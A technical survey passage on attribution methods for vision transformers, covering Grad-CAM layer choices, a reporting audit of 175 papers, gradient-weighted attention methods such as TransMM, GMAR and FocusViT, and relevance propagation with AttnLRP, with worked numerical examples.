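With patch-averaged gradients, Grad-CAM produces an all-zero map at the output of a standard vision transformer's last layer, the natural choice for someone used to convolutional networks. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing a patch token at the end of layer 12 doesn't affect any logit. The gradient is therefore zero at all 196 patches, which makes the average gradient, and hence the weight wₖ, zero for each of the 768 features.

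The same happens a few steps earlier in the layer, because the normalization and the MLP after attention process each token separately, so a patch token can no longer affect the class token. The patch rows of the last attention maps don't affect the logit either, since they only determine what the patch tokens receive. But the tokens that enter this attention step do affect the logit, because the class token uses their keys and values.

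Using the class token's gradients avoids the blank map. At the output of layer 12, this is roughly equivalent to applying the classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token. The resulting map is based on patch tokens that the model never uses and that, as Cheng (2025) points out, are also untrained.

The problem doesn't arise in models that average their patch tokens before classifying, such as Swin. If Grad-CAM uses the tokens just before the averaging, its original justification applies in full.

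### What the software computes by default

Most users never face these decisions because the software suggests a layer. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the documentation of the widely used open-source package grad-cam, suggests the first normalization of the last layer for vision transformers. MMClassification's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* suggests the same location for its own tool and warns about zero gradients after that point.

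This default measures how well each patch's features after the first 11 layers match the features that would raise the logit through the last attention step. It leaves out everything the class token gathered in those layers, which reaches the classifier through the skip connection.

Grad-CAM also largely ignores how much attention the class token pays to a particular patch. Suppose that only one feature matters for "dog", with a value of 1 in patch P1 and 2 in patch P2, and that the class token's attention weights are 0.9 for P1 and 0.1 for P2. With these weights held fixed, P1 contributes 0.9 to the logit and P2 contributes 0.2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 0.9 and 0.1, to get 0.5, then multiplies each patch's value by that average. P1 therefore scores 0.5 and P2 scores 1, even though P1 contributed more to the logit.

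HiResCAM, a variant in the same package, multiplies each position's features by that position's own gradient, which gives the correct 0.9 and 0.2. The method is gradient times input, applied to tokens instead of pixels.

pytorch_grad_cam's own instructions vary. Its tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* uses the output of the next-to-last layer for a vision transformer. These are the same tokens before normalization, so any high-norm background tokens keep their full length in the formula. The tutorial recommends the logit, not the probability, as the usual target.

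Users can also average the maps from several layers, as grad-cam suggests when it is unclear which layer will perform best. Two smoothing options reduce noise and make the maps fit objects better, but neither improvement is evidence of faithfulness.

### An audit of 175 papers

Wall and colleagues computed the maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Combining six candidates, two kinds of gradient and 12 layers gave 144 maps, and raw attention added 12 more. Some maps focused on the dog, others on its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more convincing than those from the last layer.

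Wall and colleagues' example uses a single image, and they don't present it as a benchmark. It still shows that "we used Grad-CAM" doesn't specify which map was computed. If a researcher tries several versions and publishes the one that highlights the dog because it looks plausible, that map is poor evidence that the model relied on the dog.

To find out how much papers report, they searched Google Scholar on April 17, 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept only papers from the open-access site of the main computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*. They checked the remaining 550 or so by hand and read all 175 that actually applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a transformer.

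Of the 175 papers, 101 (58%) cite only methods made for convolutional networks. Another 17 cite only the pytorch-grad-cam package, and 13 cite nothing. Eighteen cite a paper with a transformer version but don't state that they used that version. The remaining 26 (15%) either justify their adaptation or cite earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to a transformer.

Of those 26, 13 introduce or specify their own method, and the other 13 follow one of these. Five of the first 13 don't specify exactly where in the layer they take their values. In one of the five, a lung nodule classifier, Xue and colleagues (2025) average the gradient over features instead of patches, which gives one weight per patch. Their formula then adds up the weighted patches. Taken literally, this leaves a list of features with no positions, so they must have done something else to get a heatmap.

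Of the 175 papers, 135 use Grad-CAM only for illustration. Another 23 use it in their method, for example to select which patches to hide, so an unreported choice about how to apply Grad-CAM can change their results as well as their illustrations.

The audit measures reporting and doesn't test whether the maps are faithful. A paper that cites only the 2016 original may have used a sensible version, and its code may show which one. The sample excludes many journals and conferences. It also includes Swin, CLIP and several relatives of Grad-CAM, so its percentages don't describe a single practice. Wall and colleagues had to guess what some papers had done, and acknowledge that some of their classifications are debatable. None of this weakens the main finding much, because a reader of those papers would have to make the same guesses.

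### One map for each word

In models that combine images with text, Grad-CAM can also be applied to cross-attention maps. BLIP, which can judge whether a caption fits an image, uses cross-attention in which text tokens supply the queries and image tokens supply the keys and values. Each head's attention map therefore has a row for every text token and a column for every image token. The heads' outputs have one row per text token and no image positions, so they can't be turned into heatmaps.

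Wall and colleagues compute a separate map for each word. Write Aʰⱼₚ for the weight that head *h* gives to patch *p* for word *j*, and let F be the logit for "this caption matches". The weight of a head is the average gradient over that word's row, and the map is the weighted sum over heads:

wₕⱼ = (1/N) · Σₚ ∂F/∂Aʰⱼₚ,  Lⱼₚ = ReLU(Σₕ wₕⱼ Aʰⱼₚ).

Switching from "dog" to "bed" changes both the row of attention weights and the importance of each head. A second version calculates each head's importance from the text's class token, so only the row changes. This is useful when the model computes the matching score from that token, because the gradients for the other words can vanish in later layers, as they do for patches in an image classifier.

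With the caption "A dog on a white bed", different words gave different maps. The maps were more localized in intermediate layers, and in later layers those for ordinary words became diffuse or disappeared. The map for "bed" still explains the score of the whole caption, and text tokens also exchange information with each other, so the map could legitimately include the dog.

The most popular transformer version in the audit, which eight other papers follow, comes from *Align before Fuse* (2021). It uses cross-attention from the third layer of the module that combines image and text, and averages the scores over heads and words. On the validation set of RefCOCO+, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, it scored 58.5%, compared with 51.6% for a version that used the image encoder's last self-attention layer and a different matching score as its target. *Align before Fuse* describes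 the third layer as specialized in grounding, or connecting words to image regions. A map from such a layer may therefore localize objects better than it represents the model as a whole.

### What a reproducible report contains

A reader can reproduce a map only if the paper gives the model, the layer, the exact numbers that serve as the feature map, the target, the treatment of extra tokens, and how it averages or adds over patches, features, heads and words. This doesn't require much space. For the software default, the following would do:

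> We used ViT-B/16 and took the tokens after the first normalization of layer 12, excluding the class token. We averaged the gradient of the predicted class's logit over the 196 patches and used the averages to weight the 768 features. We summed the weighted features for each patch, applied ReLU, arranged the scores in a 14 by 14 grid, enlarged it by bilinear interpolation and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. We used no smoothing.

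Wall and colleagues add that claims about a map should fit the values used to compute it. For example, a cross-attention map relates to a particular text, so it shouldn't be presented as a general picture of what is important to the model's output.

### Attention Guided CAM

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, try to derive a version from the structure of the transformer. They use the CLS row of every head in every layer, so there is no layer to choose. For each entry, they compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to the attention weight and set negative gradients to zero. They multiply this by a rescaled attention score and add up the results:

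Lₚ = Σ over layers and heads of sigmoid(sₚ) · ReLU(gₚ),

where sₚ is the score from matching the class token's query with patch *p*'s key, and gₚ is the gradient.

Leem and Seo blame the softmax for bright spots in plain backgrounds, because it exaggerates differences between scores. They replace it, only in the heatmap, with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. If two patches have scores of 5 and 1, the softmax gives the first about 55 times as much weight as the second, while the sigmoid gives them 0.99 and 0.73. The sigmoid makes the spots fade, but the model still used the 55-to-1 ratio to make its prediction. If background tokens store information about the whole image, as Darcet and colleagues think, the sigmoid partly hides where the class token gets that information.

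The derivation also simplifies the gradient by tracing it back along the class token's skip connections and leaving out paths through later attention steps. Because the method uses only the class token's attention rows, it misses information passed between patches before it reaches the class token.

Leem and Seo take the gradient with respect to the softmax weight, although their feature map uses the sigmoid. They argue that the two gradients are nearly equal if attention scores vary smoothly. This would require the ratio of the two functions' slopes to be about 1, but with 197 equal scores it is about 0.02. The ratio also grows at the attention peaks, where the method is meant to differ, so it can change the ranking of patches, which a constant factor would not. The method is better regarded as a deliberate correction than as the model's true gradient.

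The correction improves localization a lot. On ImageNet, the overlap between the highlighted region and the object's box, as a share of their combined area, was 0.52 for Attention Guided CAM, compared with 0.36 for rollout and 0.20 for a relevance propagation method. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which counts only pixels above half the map's range, so a map with one sharp peak covers very little. Of the relevance method's highlighted pixels, 91% were on the object, compared with 83% for Attention Guided CAM, but they covered only 22% of it.

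Attention Guided CAM also came first in a removal test, which doesn't use such a cutoff, but by a much smaller margin. It scored 0.37, compared with 0.34 for the relevance method and 0.27 for rollout.

Plain Grad-CAM did very badly in the same tests. Its overlap was 0.07, and its removal score was also 0.07, compared with 0.19 for raw attention. But Leem and Seo cite only the 2016 paper for this baseline and don't say which layer or feature map they used, so it is unclear which version of Grad-CAM they tested.

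## Weighting attention heads by gradients

Gradient-weighted attention uses all the layers, as rollout does, and depends on the chosen class, as Grad-CAM does. It multiplies each entry of an attention map by the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the entry, before combining heads and layers.

### Two heads and two animals

Suppose a picture shows a cat in patch P1 and a dog in patch P2, and a layer has two heads. In the class token's row, head 1 gives a weight of 0.7 to P1 and 0.1 to P2, and head 2 does the reverse. (The other 0.2 goes to the class token itself.) Rollout averages the heads, so both patches get 0.4 whether the question is about the cat or the dog. Weighting the heads by gradients gives the patches different scores depending on the animal. Each cell in the table below gives the number for P1 and then the number for P2.

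| | Attention | Gradient for "cat" | Product | Gradient for "dog" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7, 0.1 | 2, −1 | 1.4, −0.1 | −1, 1 | −0.7, 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1, 0.7 | −1, 0.5 | −0.1, 0.35 | 0.5, 2 | 0.05, 1.4 |
| Average after setting negatives to zero | | | **0.7, 0.175** | | **0.025, 0.75** |

For "cat", P1 scores four times as high as P2. For "dog", P2 scores 30 times as high as P1.

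The gradient also brings in the value vectors, which rollout ignores. A head's output for token *i* is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so the derivative of the logit F with respect to one weight is

∂F/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value vector of token *j* and gᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to the head's output for token *i*. If P1's value vector were a tenth as long, its score would also be a tenth as large. The vector gᵢ depends on the output matrix and on everything after it, including the later MLPs. So the score is gradient times input again, with attention weights as the input.

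### From relevance to plain attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, introduced a version of this that doesn't use the attention weights themselves. They first run relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through the network and gives every attention entry a share of it. They then multiply this share by the gradient. With Rel for the table of shares, ∇A for the table of gradients, ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry and ⁺ for setting negative entries to zero, each layer gets the table

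Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ Rel)⁺.

As in rollout, the identity matrix represents the skip connection, and the map is the class token's row of the product Ā₁₂ · Ā₁₁ · … · Ā₁. Rollout gives attention and the skip connection equal weight, but here the rows of the gradient-weighted part can have any sum, so the balance between attention and the skip connection depends on how large the gradients are. Chefer and colleagues later called this method Transformer Attribution.

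A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention map:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,  R ← R + Ā · R.

R starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs once per layer from the bottom to the top. Since R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, the result is the same kind of product as before. Most people know this method as TransMM, and the cat and dog example uses it. It is much easier to implement than relevance propagation, which needs a custom implementation of every layer, because it needs only a few hooks to read the attention maps and their gradients.

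### Rules for text and images together

TransMM also covers models with cross-attention, where the tokens of one stream attend to those of another. LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, has one stream for text and one for image regions. The matrix R(s,q) records how much the tokens of stream *s* draw on the tokens of stream *q*, so two streams give four matrices. The two within a stream start as identity matrices, and the two across streams start at zero because no information has passed between the streams yet.

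When stream *s* attends to itself, both of its tables change:

R(s,s) ← R(s,s) + Ā · R(s,s)
R(s,q) ← R(s,q) + Ā · R(s,q)

The second line adds the image information that a token receives indirectly, through other tokens. If the word "dog" has a score of 0.5 for an image region and the class token then attends to "dog" with a weight of 0.4, the class token's score for that region rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

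When stream *s* attends to stream *q*, the rules are

R(s,q) ← R(s,q) + N(s)ᵀ · Ā · N(q)
R(s,s) ← R(s,s) + Ā · R(q,s)

To compute N(s), the method subtracts the identity from R(s,s), divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content it has gathered from other tokens. The last rule accounts for text information that entered the image stream earlier and now returns to the text stream. In LXMERT the class token is the first text token, so its row in R(text, text) scores the words and its row in R(text, image) scores the image regions.

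The factor N(q) is justified because attention has already mixed the image tokens with one another. N(s)ᵀ is harder to justify. The head's output combines only value vectors from *q*, so tracing where the information came from would give Ā · N(q) alone. The extra factor credits a text token with what other text tokens took from the image, in proportion to how much that token had contributed to them.

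In an encoder-decoder model, information flows only from the encoder to the decoder. DETR, an object detector, encodes the image, and then a set of query tokens, each of which may represent one object, attend to the encoded image. The image tokens never attend to the queries, so the last rule does not apply. Row *j* of R(query, image) is the heatmap for the *j*-th object.

### The original results

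Chefer and colleagues tested both methods on ViT-Base with a removal test. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's validation images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. For Transformer Attribution they also measured the overlap with object outlines in 4,276 images. Their version of Grad-CAM uses the class token's attention rows in the last layer. All numbers are percentages and refer to maps of the predicted class.

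| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| TransMM | 17.32 | 54.61 | not tested |

The two gradient-weighted methods score nearly the same, so relevance propagation added almost nothing here. They lead rollout by about three points in one removal test and about one in the other. According to an ablation, part of this lead comes from the gradients and part from combining the layers. When the maps explained the true class instead of the predicted one, Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 (lower is better) and from 54.16 to 55.04. This suggests that the maps respond to the class, though the true and predicted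 classes are the same for most images.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested transformer-attribution maps on 2,000 images by adding pixels to a blank image in the order given by each map. The area under the confidence curve was 0.20 higher than with a random order.

Chefer and colleagues tested LXMERT on 10,000 questions from a visual question answering dataset, removing image regions or words. When the image regions rated most relevant were removed first, TransMM scored 51.10 (lower is better), compared with 52.75 for Transformer Attribution, 54.17 for raw attention and 57.23 for rollout. In the opposite order, where higher is better, the scores were 63.24, 61.46, 61.34 and 58.64, respectively. The gaps are small partly because LXMERT can often guess the answer from the question alone, so accuracy never falls to zero. When the words rated most relevant were removed first, TransMM and Transformer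 Attribution were almost tied at 21.61 and 21.68, much better than raw attention at 32.56.

The LXMERT results only weakly support the more elaborate parts of the cross-attention rule. Dropping either the normalization or the two N factors slightly improved the score for removing the highest-scoring regions first (to 50.60 and 50.57, respectively) and slightly worsened the score for the opposite order.

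VisualBERT puts words and image regions in a single sequence and uses only self-attention, so it needs only the first rule. On this model, TransMM again performed close to Transformer Attribution overall, and better in the test on words.

The methods differed most on DETR. Chefer and colleagues turned each object's heatmap into a mask and compared it with the object's outline. The average precision, which here measures localization rather than faithfulness, was 13.1 for TransMM, 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. But they counted a mask as correct if it overlapped the outline by 20%, instead of the usual 50%, and left out small objects. They report that with a stricter threshold, TransMM was only two to three times better than chance and the other methods were barely above it. They also had to adapt the competing methods, which weren't designed for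 cross-attention.

### What the positive part discards

In the example, the cat patch (P1) counts against "dog" and would score −0.325 for that class if the negative products stayed in the average. TransMM gives it 0.025, which looks like weak support. A user who wants to know why a model hesitated between two classes therefore can't see the evidence against each one. BiCAM, Su and Luo's method, keeps such negative scores.

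Setting negatives to zero before averaging also prevents heads from canceling each other. If one head contributes +1 and another −1 through the same patch, the layer's total is zero, but the formula averages 1 and 0 to get 0.5. Chefer and colleagues criticize rollout because it adds up contributions that should cancel, but their own formula does this across heads.

Removing the negative scores does make sense, though, if the method multiplies layers. Suppose P1 passes information to P2 in layer 1, P2 passes it on to the class token in layer 2, and both steps have negative scores. The layer 1 score uses the gradient of the final logit, so its negative sign already means that this information lowers the logit. Multiplying the two scores would give a positive result and wrongly count the information as support. A method that keeps the signs therefore has to combine layers another way, such as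 by adding them.

### A gradient describes only one point

A gradient measures the effect of small changes around the actual image, and the softmax in the attention formula can make it misleading. Suppose a head in layer 8 divides its attention between two patches whose scores differ by 10. The softmax gives the first patch a weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the difference is only about 0.00005. If information from a patch in layer 3 made the difference so large, almost no gradient reaches that patch through the scores, yet removing it could shift the head's attention to the other patch. Integrated Gradients would help here, but it needs many more passes through the model. Information that travels through the value vectors doesn't have this problem.

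If the target is a probability instead of a logit, the gradient also passes through the output softmax. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so a confident prediction has gradients about 25 times smaller. In a single layer, this would only scale down the whole map, but with several layers it can change the ranking of patches.

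Suppose patch P1 reaches the class token directly with a score of 0.3. Patch P2 reaches it directly with 0.2 and through a third patch with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If every gradient shrinks to a tenth, P1's score falls to 0.03. P2's direct score falls to 0.02, but its score through the third patch falls to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, because a path through two layers multiplies two gradients of the same output. P2's total is now 0.022, below P1's. Scaling all the logits down would have the same effect, although the model would still rank the classes in the same order.

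### GMAR: one weight per head

Several newer methods keep the basic idea and change one part of it. *GMAR* (2025), by Jo, Jang and Park, changes only how rollout averages the heads. For each head, it adds up the absolute values of the gradients (or takes the square root of the sum of their squares). It then scales the results so that they sum to 1 and uses them as weights. As printed, the algorithm calculates one weight per head number and uses it in every layer, so, like RFEM, it ignores the mixing of heads between layers.

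In the cat and dog example, the absolute gradients for "cat" add up to 3 for head 1 and 1.5 for head 2, so the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. P1 then scores 0.5 and P2 scores 0.3. For "dog", the scores are 0.37 and 0.43. The order of the patches still changes with the class, but their scores differ much less than with TransMM. Taking the absolute value also discards the gradient's sign, so a head that counts strongly against "dog" gets as much weight as one that counts strongly for it.

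On a ViT-Large model and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images from 200 classes, GMAR improved on rollout in all four tests. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was about 10.6, compared with 12.17 for rollout and 10.09 for Grad-CAM. The advantage over rollout didn't carry over to ImageNet. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) retested GMAR, their own method, on 800 images with ViT-B. GMAR scored 0.396 on deletion and rollout 0.397. On insertion, where higher is better, GMAR scored 0.653 and rollout 0.654.

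They also measured class sensitivity, which compares the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. GMAR scored 0.000, the same as rollout. The class affects a GMAR map only through a few positive weights, which evidently differ very little between classes.

Transformer Attribution scored 0.027 for class sensitivity on the same model. The printed formula is 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two maps. It can't produce a value below 0.5, so the table presumably uses (1 − ρ)/2, which would mean the maps had a rank correlation of about 0.95. Some of this similarity may be correct, because the runner-up is often a closely related class, such as another breed of dog. A higher score isn't always better either, since maps of pure noise would score about 0.5. Still, a method can evidently produce nearly the same map for two classes even though its formula includes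 the class.

Which method did better also depended on model size. In the deletion test, where lower scores are better, Transformer Attribution did much better than rollout on ViT-B (0.309 vs. 0.397) but worse on ViT-L (0.609 vs. 0.564).

### FocusViT: choosing the layers by a test score

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient twice. It computes (∇A ⊙ A)⁺ for each head, as in TransMM, and then weights the heads by their share of the absolute gradients, as in GMAR. In the example, this increases the ratio of P1's score to P2's for "cat" from four to eight. It then adds the layers instead of multiplying them, which avoids the problem of multiplying gradients.

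FocusViT also skips the early layers, which Ali and colleagues consider noisy. An earlier method, SkipPLUS, uses a rule of thumb for how many to skip. FocusViT instead tries different starting layers on validation images and keeps the one with the best insertion or deletion score. Choosing the layer this way is reasonable if the goal is to do well on that test, but it makes a good result on a similar test less informative.

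The paper's main measure, faithfulness correlation, tests whether hiding random groups of features changes the output more when the groups have higher total scores. FocusViT came first on all five datasets, which include flowers, pets and indoor scenes. But a perfect score is 1, and FocusViT scored between 0.034 and 0.064 on four of the datasets, so even the best maps there barely predicted the effect of hiding features. On the fifth, Caltech-101, it scored 0.156, compared with 0.015 for the next best method.

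The comparison includes a relevance method by Chefer and colleagues but not TransMM, the method most similar to FocusViT. It also lacks a version of FocusViT that uses all the layers, so the benefit of skipping some of them is unknown. Ali and colleagues define sparseness as how concentrated a map is but count low values as better. They conclude from FocusViT's low values that its maps are sparser, although those values seem to show the opposite.

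The formulas use the gradient of "the loss", while other passages mention the class logit. With the usual training loss, the two gradients have opposite signs for the correct class. Keeping the positive part of the loss gradient would therefore highlight evidence against the class, so anyone reimplementing the method has to check which gradient to use.

### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation: Grad-CAM inside rollout

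For their newer method, Jo and colleagues insert a finished Grad-CAM map into rollout. They rescale the map so that its lowest patch gets 0 and its highest gets 1, and set the class token to 1. With dⱼ for the resulting number for token *j*, every layer's table becomes

Tᵢⱼ = (A + I)ᵢⱼ · dⱼ / Σₖ (A + I)ᵢₖ · dₖ,

where A is the average over heads. The published formula also multiplies by dᵢ, but as Jo and colleagues point out, this factor cancels when each row is divided by its sum. The method then multiplies the tables as usual. Information can flow from a patch only to the extent that Grad-CAM already scored it highly, and the patch with the lowest score drops out completely.

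Class sensitivity rose to 0.259 on ViT-B, but plain Grad-CAM had 0.262. The new method and Grad-CAM had about the same deletion scores (0.249 and 0.248), and the new method was slightly better on insertion (0.755 and 0.748). Its clearest gain was in a test that keeps only the top tenth of the patches and measures how much of the model's confidence remains. The model kept 63% of its confidence with the new method, 57% with Grad-CAM and 27% with rollout. Attention Guided CAM did better in all three removal tests, with 67% in the last one, where LeGrad, which also uses gradients of attention maps, reached 65%.

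In one ablation, Jo and colleagues ran ordinary rollout and multiplied the finished map once by the Grad-CAM map. This gave a class sensitivity of 0.252 and kept 62.9% of the confidence, almost the same as the full method. So most of the benefit comes from combining the two maps rather than from steering the flow inside each layer.

The full method has a large advantage on only one measure, how well the maps at intermediate layers agree with the final map. Jo and colleagues introduced this measure, and using the same Grad-CAM scores at every layer naturally makes the maps agree. The paper gives conflicting values for this measure with the same method and model, 0.103 in one table and 0.865 in another. Jo and colleagues also report the share of the total score that falls on the top tenth of the patches, but acknowledge that this measures concentration, not correctness.

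### Gates from a sparse autoencoder

Chest X-rays are a common test for these methods. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* found that relevance propagation for transformers outperformed attention maps on these images. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tries to improve TransMM with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each token from a few directions, called features, in a dictionary of 49,152. Each patch token may use up to 128 features. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as fur or printed text.

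For each patch, Šula multiplies the strength of every feature by the gradient of the logit along that feature's direction and adds up the products. He compares this sum with the median for the image's patches to get a gate, a factor above 1 for high sums and below 1 for low ones. He then multiplies the patch's column in TransMM's table Ā by the gate. For the X-rays, he applied gates in layers 2 to 4, with factors from 0.02 to 50.

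The model, a ViT-B/16, distinguishes COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs with 95.4% accuracy. Šula used three tests that hide patches. Faithfulness correlation rose from 0.309 with TransMM to 0.442 with the gates. SaCo, which hides groups of patches separately and checks whether higher-scoring groups matter more, rose from 0.459 to 0.507 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pixel flipping, which hides patches in order from the highest score down, improved from 93.2 to 83.1 (lower is better). Results on endoscopy images and ImageNet also improved, although the pixel-flipping gain on endoscopy wasn't statistically significant.

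Šula chose the layers and the strength of the gates by their scores on the same three measures, using validation images. He reports results on separate test images, so the gains don't come from fitting particular images. They may still be specific to these measures, which all replace patches with an average value. He didn't test whether the maps help doctors notice a model's mistakes.

He attributes the gains to the meaning of the features, but the formula doesn't require this. Let g be the gradient for a patch token, f the list of feature strengths and D the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The sum is then

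Σₖ (Dᵀg)ₖ · fₖ = g · (Df),

and Df is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token, apart from a possible constant. The individual features disappear from the result. In layers 2 to 4 the reconstruction captures 91% to 94% of the variance in the tokens, so the gate is close to plain gradient times input on the token itself.

As a control, Šula shuffled the columns of D, which lowered SaCo to 0.434 and faithfulness correlation to 0.319. He takes this as evidence that the features must have the right meaning. But shuffling also ruins the reconstruction, so any method based on gradient times input would score lower. A better control would use the original token without an autoencoder, but the thesis doesn't include that test.

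The features are still useful for inspecting what the gates do. On ImageNet, one feature responded to text overlays, and the gates reduced the weight of those patches. The gates change only the heatmap, so they can't keep the model from using the text as a shortcut, although Šula suggests they probably do. If the model relied on a watermark, hiding it from the map would make the map less faithful. In other cases the gates suppressed the fur of a giant panda and the feathers of a vulture, which made the scores worse.

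The location of a feature can be misleading too. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) added patches to a blank image and measured how quickly a feature became active again. The feature returned sooner when the patches were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by where it had been active. In a transformer, the patch where a feature appears may have received it from another patch, in which case a gate on the first patch gives weight to the wrong part of the image.

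## Relevance propagation: scores that add up to the prediction

TransMM's scores rank patches, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the patch supplied 0.4 of the logit, or any other particular share. Relevance propagation (LRP) aims for scores that do measure each patch's share. It starts with the logit of the chosen class and passes it backward through the network, splitting it at every operation among that operation's inputs, until each patch or pixel has a share. If nothing is lost along the way, the shares add up to the logit.

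Bach and colleagues introduced relevance propagation in 2015 for networks without attention, and Chefer and colleagues' Transformer Attribution used it as one component. Extending it to a whole transformer took longer, because there is no obvious way to split the output of several transformer operations among their inputs.

### Conservation and the basic rule

Conservation means that the total relevance, R, is the same in every layer and equals the logit:

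Σⱼ R(aⱼ) = Σᵢ R(yᵢ) = F(x),

where the aⱼ are the inputs of a layer and the yᵢ its outputs. For a linear layer, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ, the basic rule is

R(aⱼ) = Σᵢ (wᵢⱼaⱼ / yᵢ) · R(yᵢ).

Each input receives a fraction of an output's relevance in proportion to what it added to that output. The fractions for each output sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same.

Suppose a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and the layer computes y₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ = 5 and y₂ = −a₁ + 3a₂ = 1. The logit is y₁ + 2y₂ = 7, so y₁ has relevance 5 and y₂ has relevance 2. Input a₁ contributes 4 to y₁ and −2 to y₂, so its relevance is (4/5) · 5 + (−2/1) · 2 = 0. The relevance of a₂ is (1/5) · 5 + (3/1) · 2 = 7. This is correct because the logit simplifies to 7a₂, which doesn't depend on a₁.

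If y₂ had been 0.01 instead of 1, the fractions would have been very large. Implementations limit this by adding a small stabilizer to the denominator, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

Biases, the constants that most layers add to their outputs, cause a larger loss. If y₁ were 2a₁ + a₂ + 5 = 10, the inputs would account for only half of it. Treating the bias as an extra input that always equals 1 keeps the total including biases correct. But a bias isn't part of the image, so the heatmap adds up to less than the logit.

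### Why transformers break conservation

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, applying the basic rule at every layer gives the same map as gradient times input. In a transformer, gradient times input can fail completely, as a small function shows:

f(x) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²),

which divides x₁ by the length of the vector x. At x = (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 for x₁ and −0.096 for x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

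Gradient times input sums to zero for any function whose output doesn't change when all its inputs are scaled by the same factor. Here, doubling both inputs also doubles the length, so the output stays at 0.6. If we instead hold the length constant at 5, the function becomes x₁/5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

Layer normalization does nearly the same thing as f. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input keeps only the fraction ε / (Var + ε) of the relevance at this step. With a variance of 1 and ε of 10⁻⁶, that is about a millionth. Skip connections carry relevance around most normalizations in a vision transformer, but the last one is between the class token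 and the classifier, so every path goes through it.

Attention has a different problem. A token affects a head's output through both its value vector and the attention weight it attracts, and gradient times input counts both. Ali and colleagues assumed for simplicity that tokens and attention scores average zero, and derived a resulting error of twice the covariance between the scores and the tokens, multiplied by the gradient. Scores and tokens are likely to covary because the model computes the scores from the tokens, so some heads get too much weight in the map and others too little.

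They also measured the failure in a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, by comparing the sum of the gradient-times-input scores with the model's output for each example. The sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

### AttnLRP, operation by operation

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) supplies a rule for each operation in a transformer. Each rule is derived by replacing the operation with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation around a reference point. The linear part distributes relevance to the inputs, and whatever is left over counts as a bias.

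| Operation | Rule | Does it conserve the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps, including those for queries, keys and values | In proportion to each input's contribution | Yes, apart from biases and the stabilizer |
| The products QKᵀ and AV | Half to each factor | Yes, apart from the stabilizer |
| Softmax | Taylor expansion at the actual input | No |
| Layer normalization | Pass each entry's relevance straight through | Yes |
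| Activation functions in the MLPs | Pass each entry's relevance straight through | Yes |

We can apply the rules to one head using the earlier example, where the class token's attention weights are 0.9 for patch P1 and 0.1 for P2, and the only feature that matters has a value of 1 in P1 and 2 in P2. The head's output is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 1.1, and we assume its relevance is also 1.1.

Relevance travels backward, so it reaches the product AV first. P1's term has a relevance of 0.9 and P2's has 0.2. The rule splits each term's relevance equally between its attention weight and its value, so P1's weight and value receive 0.45 each, and P2's receive 0.10 each.

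Next, the softmax rule passes the weights' share back to the attention scores. With sᵢ for the score of patch *i* and Aᵢ for its weight, the Taylor expansion gives

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ)).

Scores of 2.2 and 0 produce weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. P1's score then gets a relevance of 2.2 · (0.45 − 0.9 · 0.55) ≈ −0.10, and P2's gets 0. P1's relevance is negative because P2 has the larger value, so attending more to P1 would lower the output. Total relevance falls from 0.55 to −0.10 in this step because the difference goes to the bias term and doesn't reach the image.

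The product QKᵀ finally splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. From there, the linear rule takes over.

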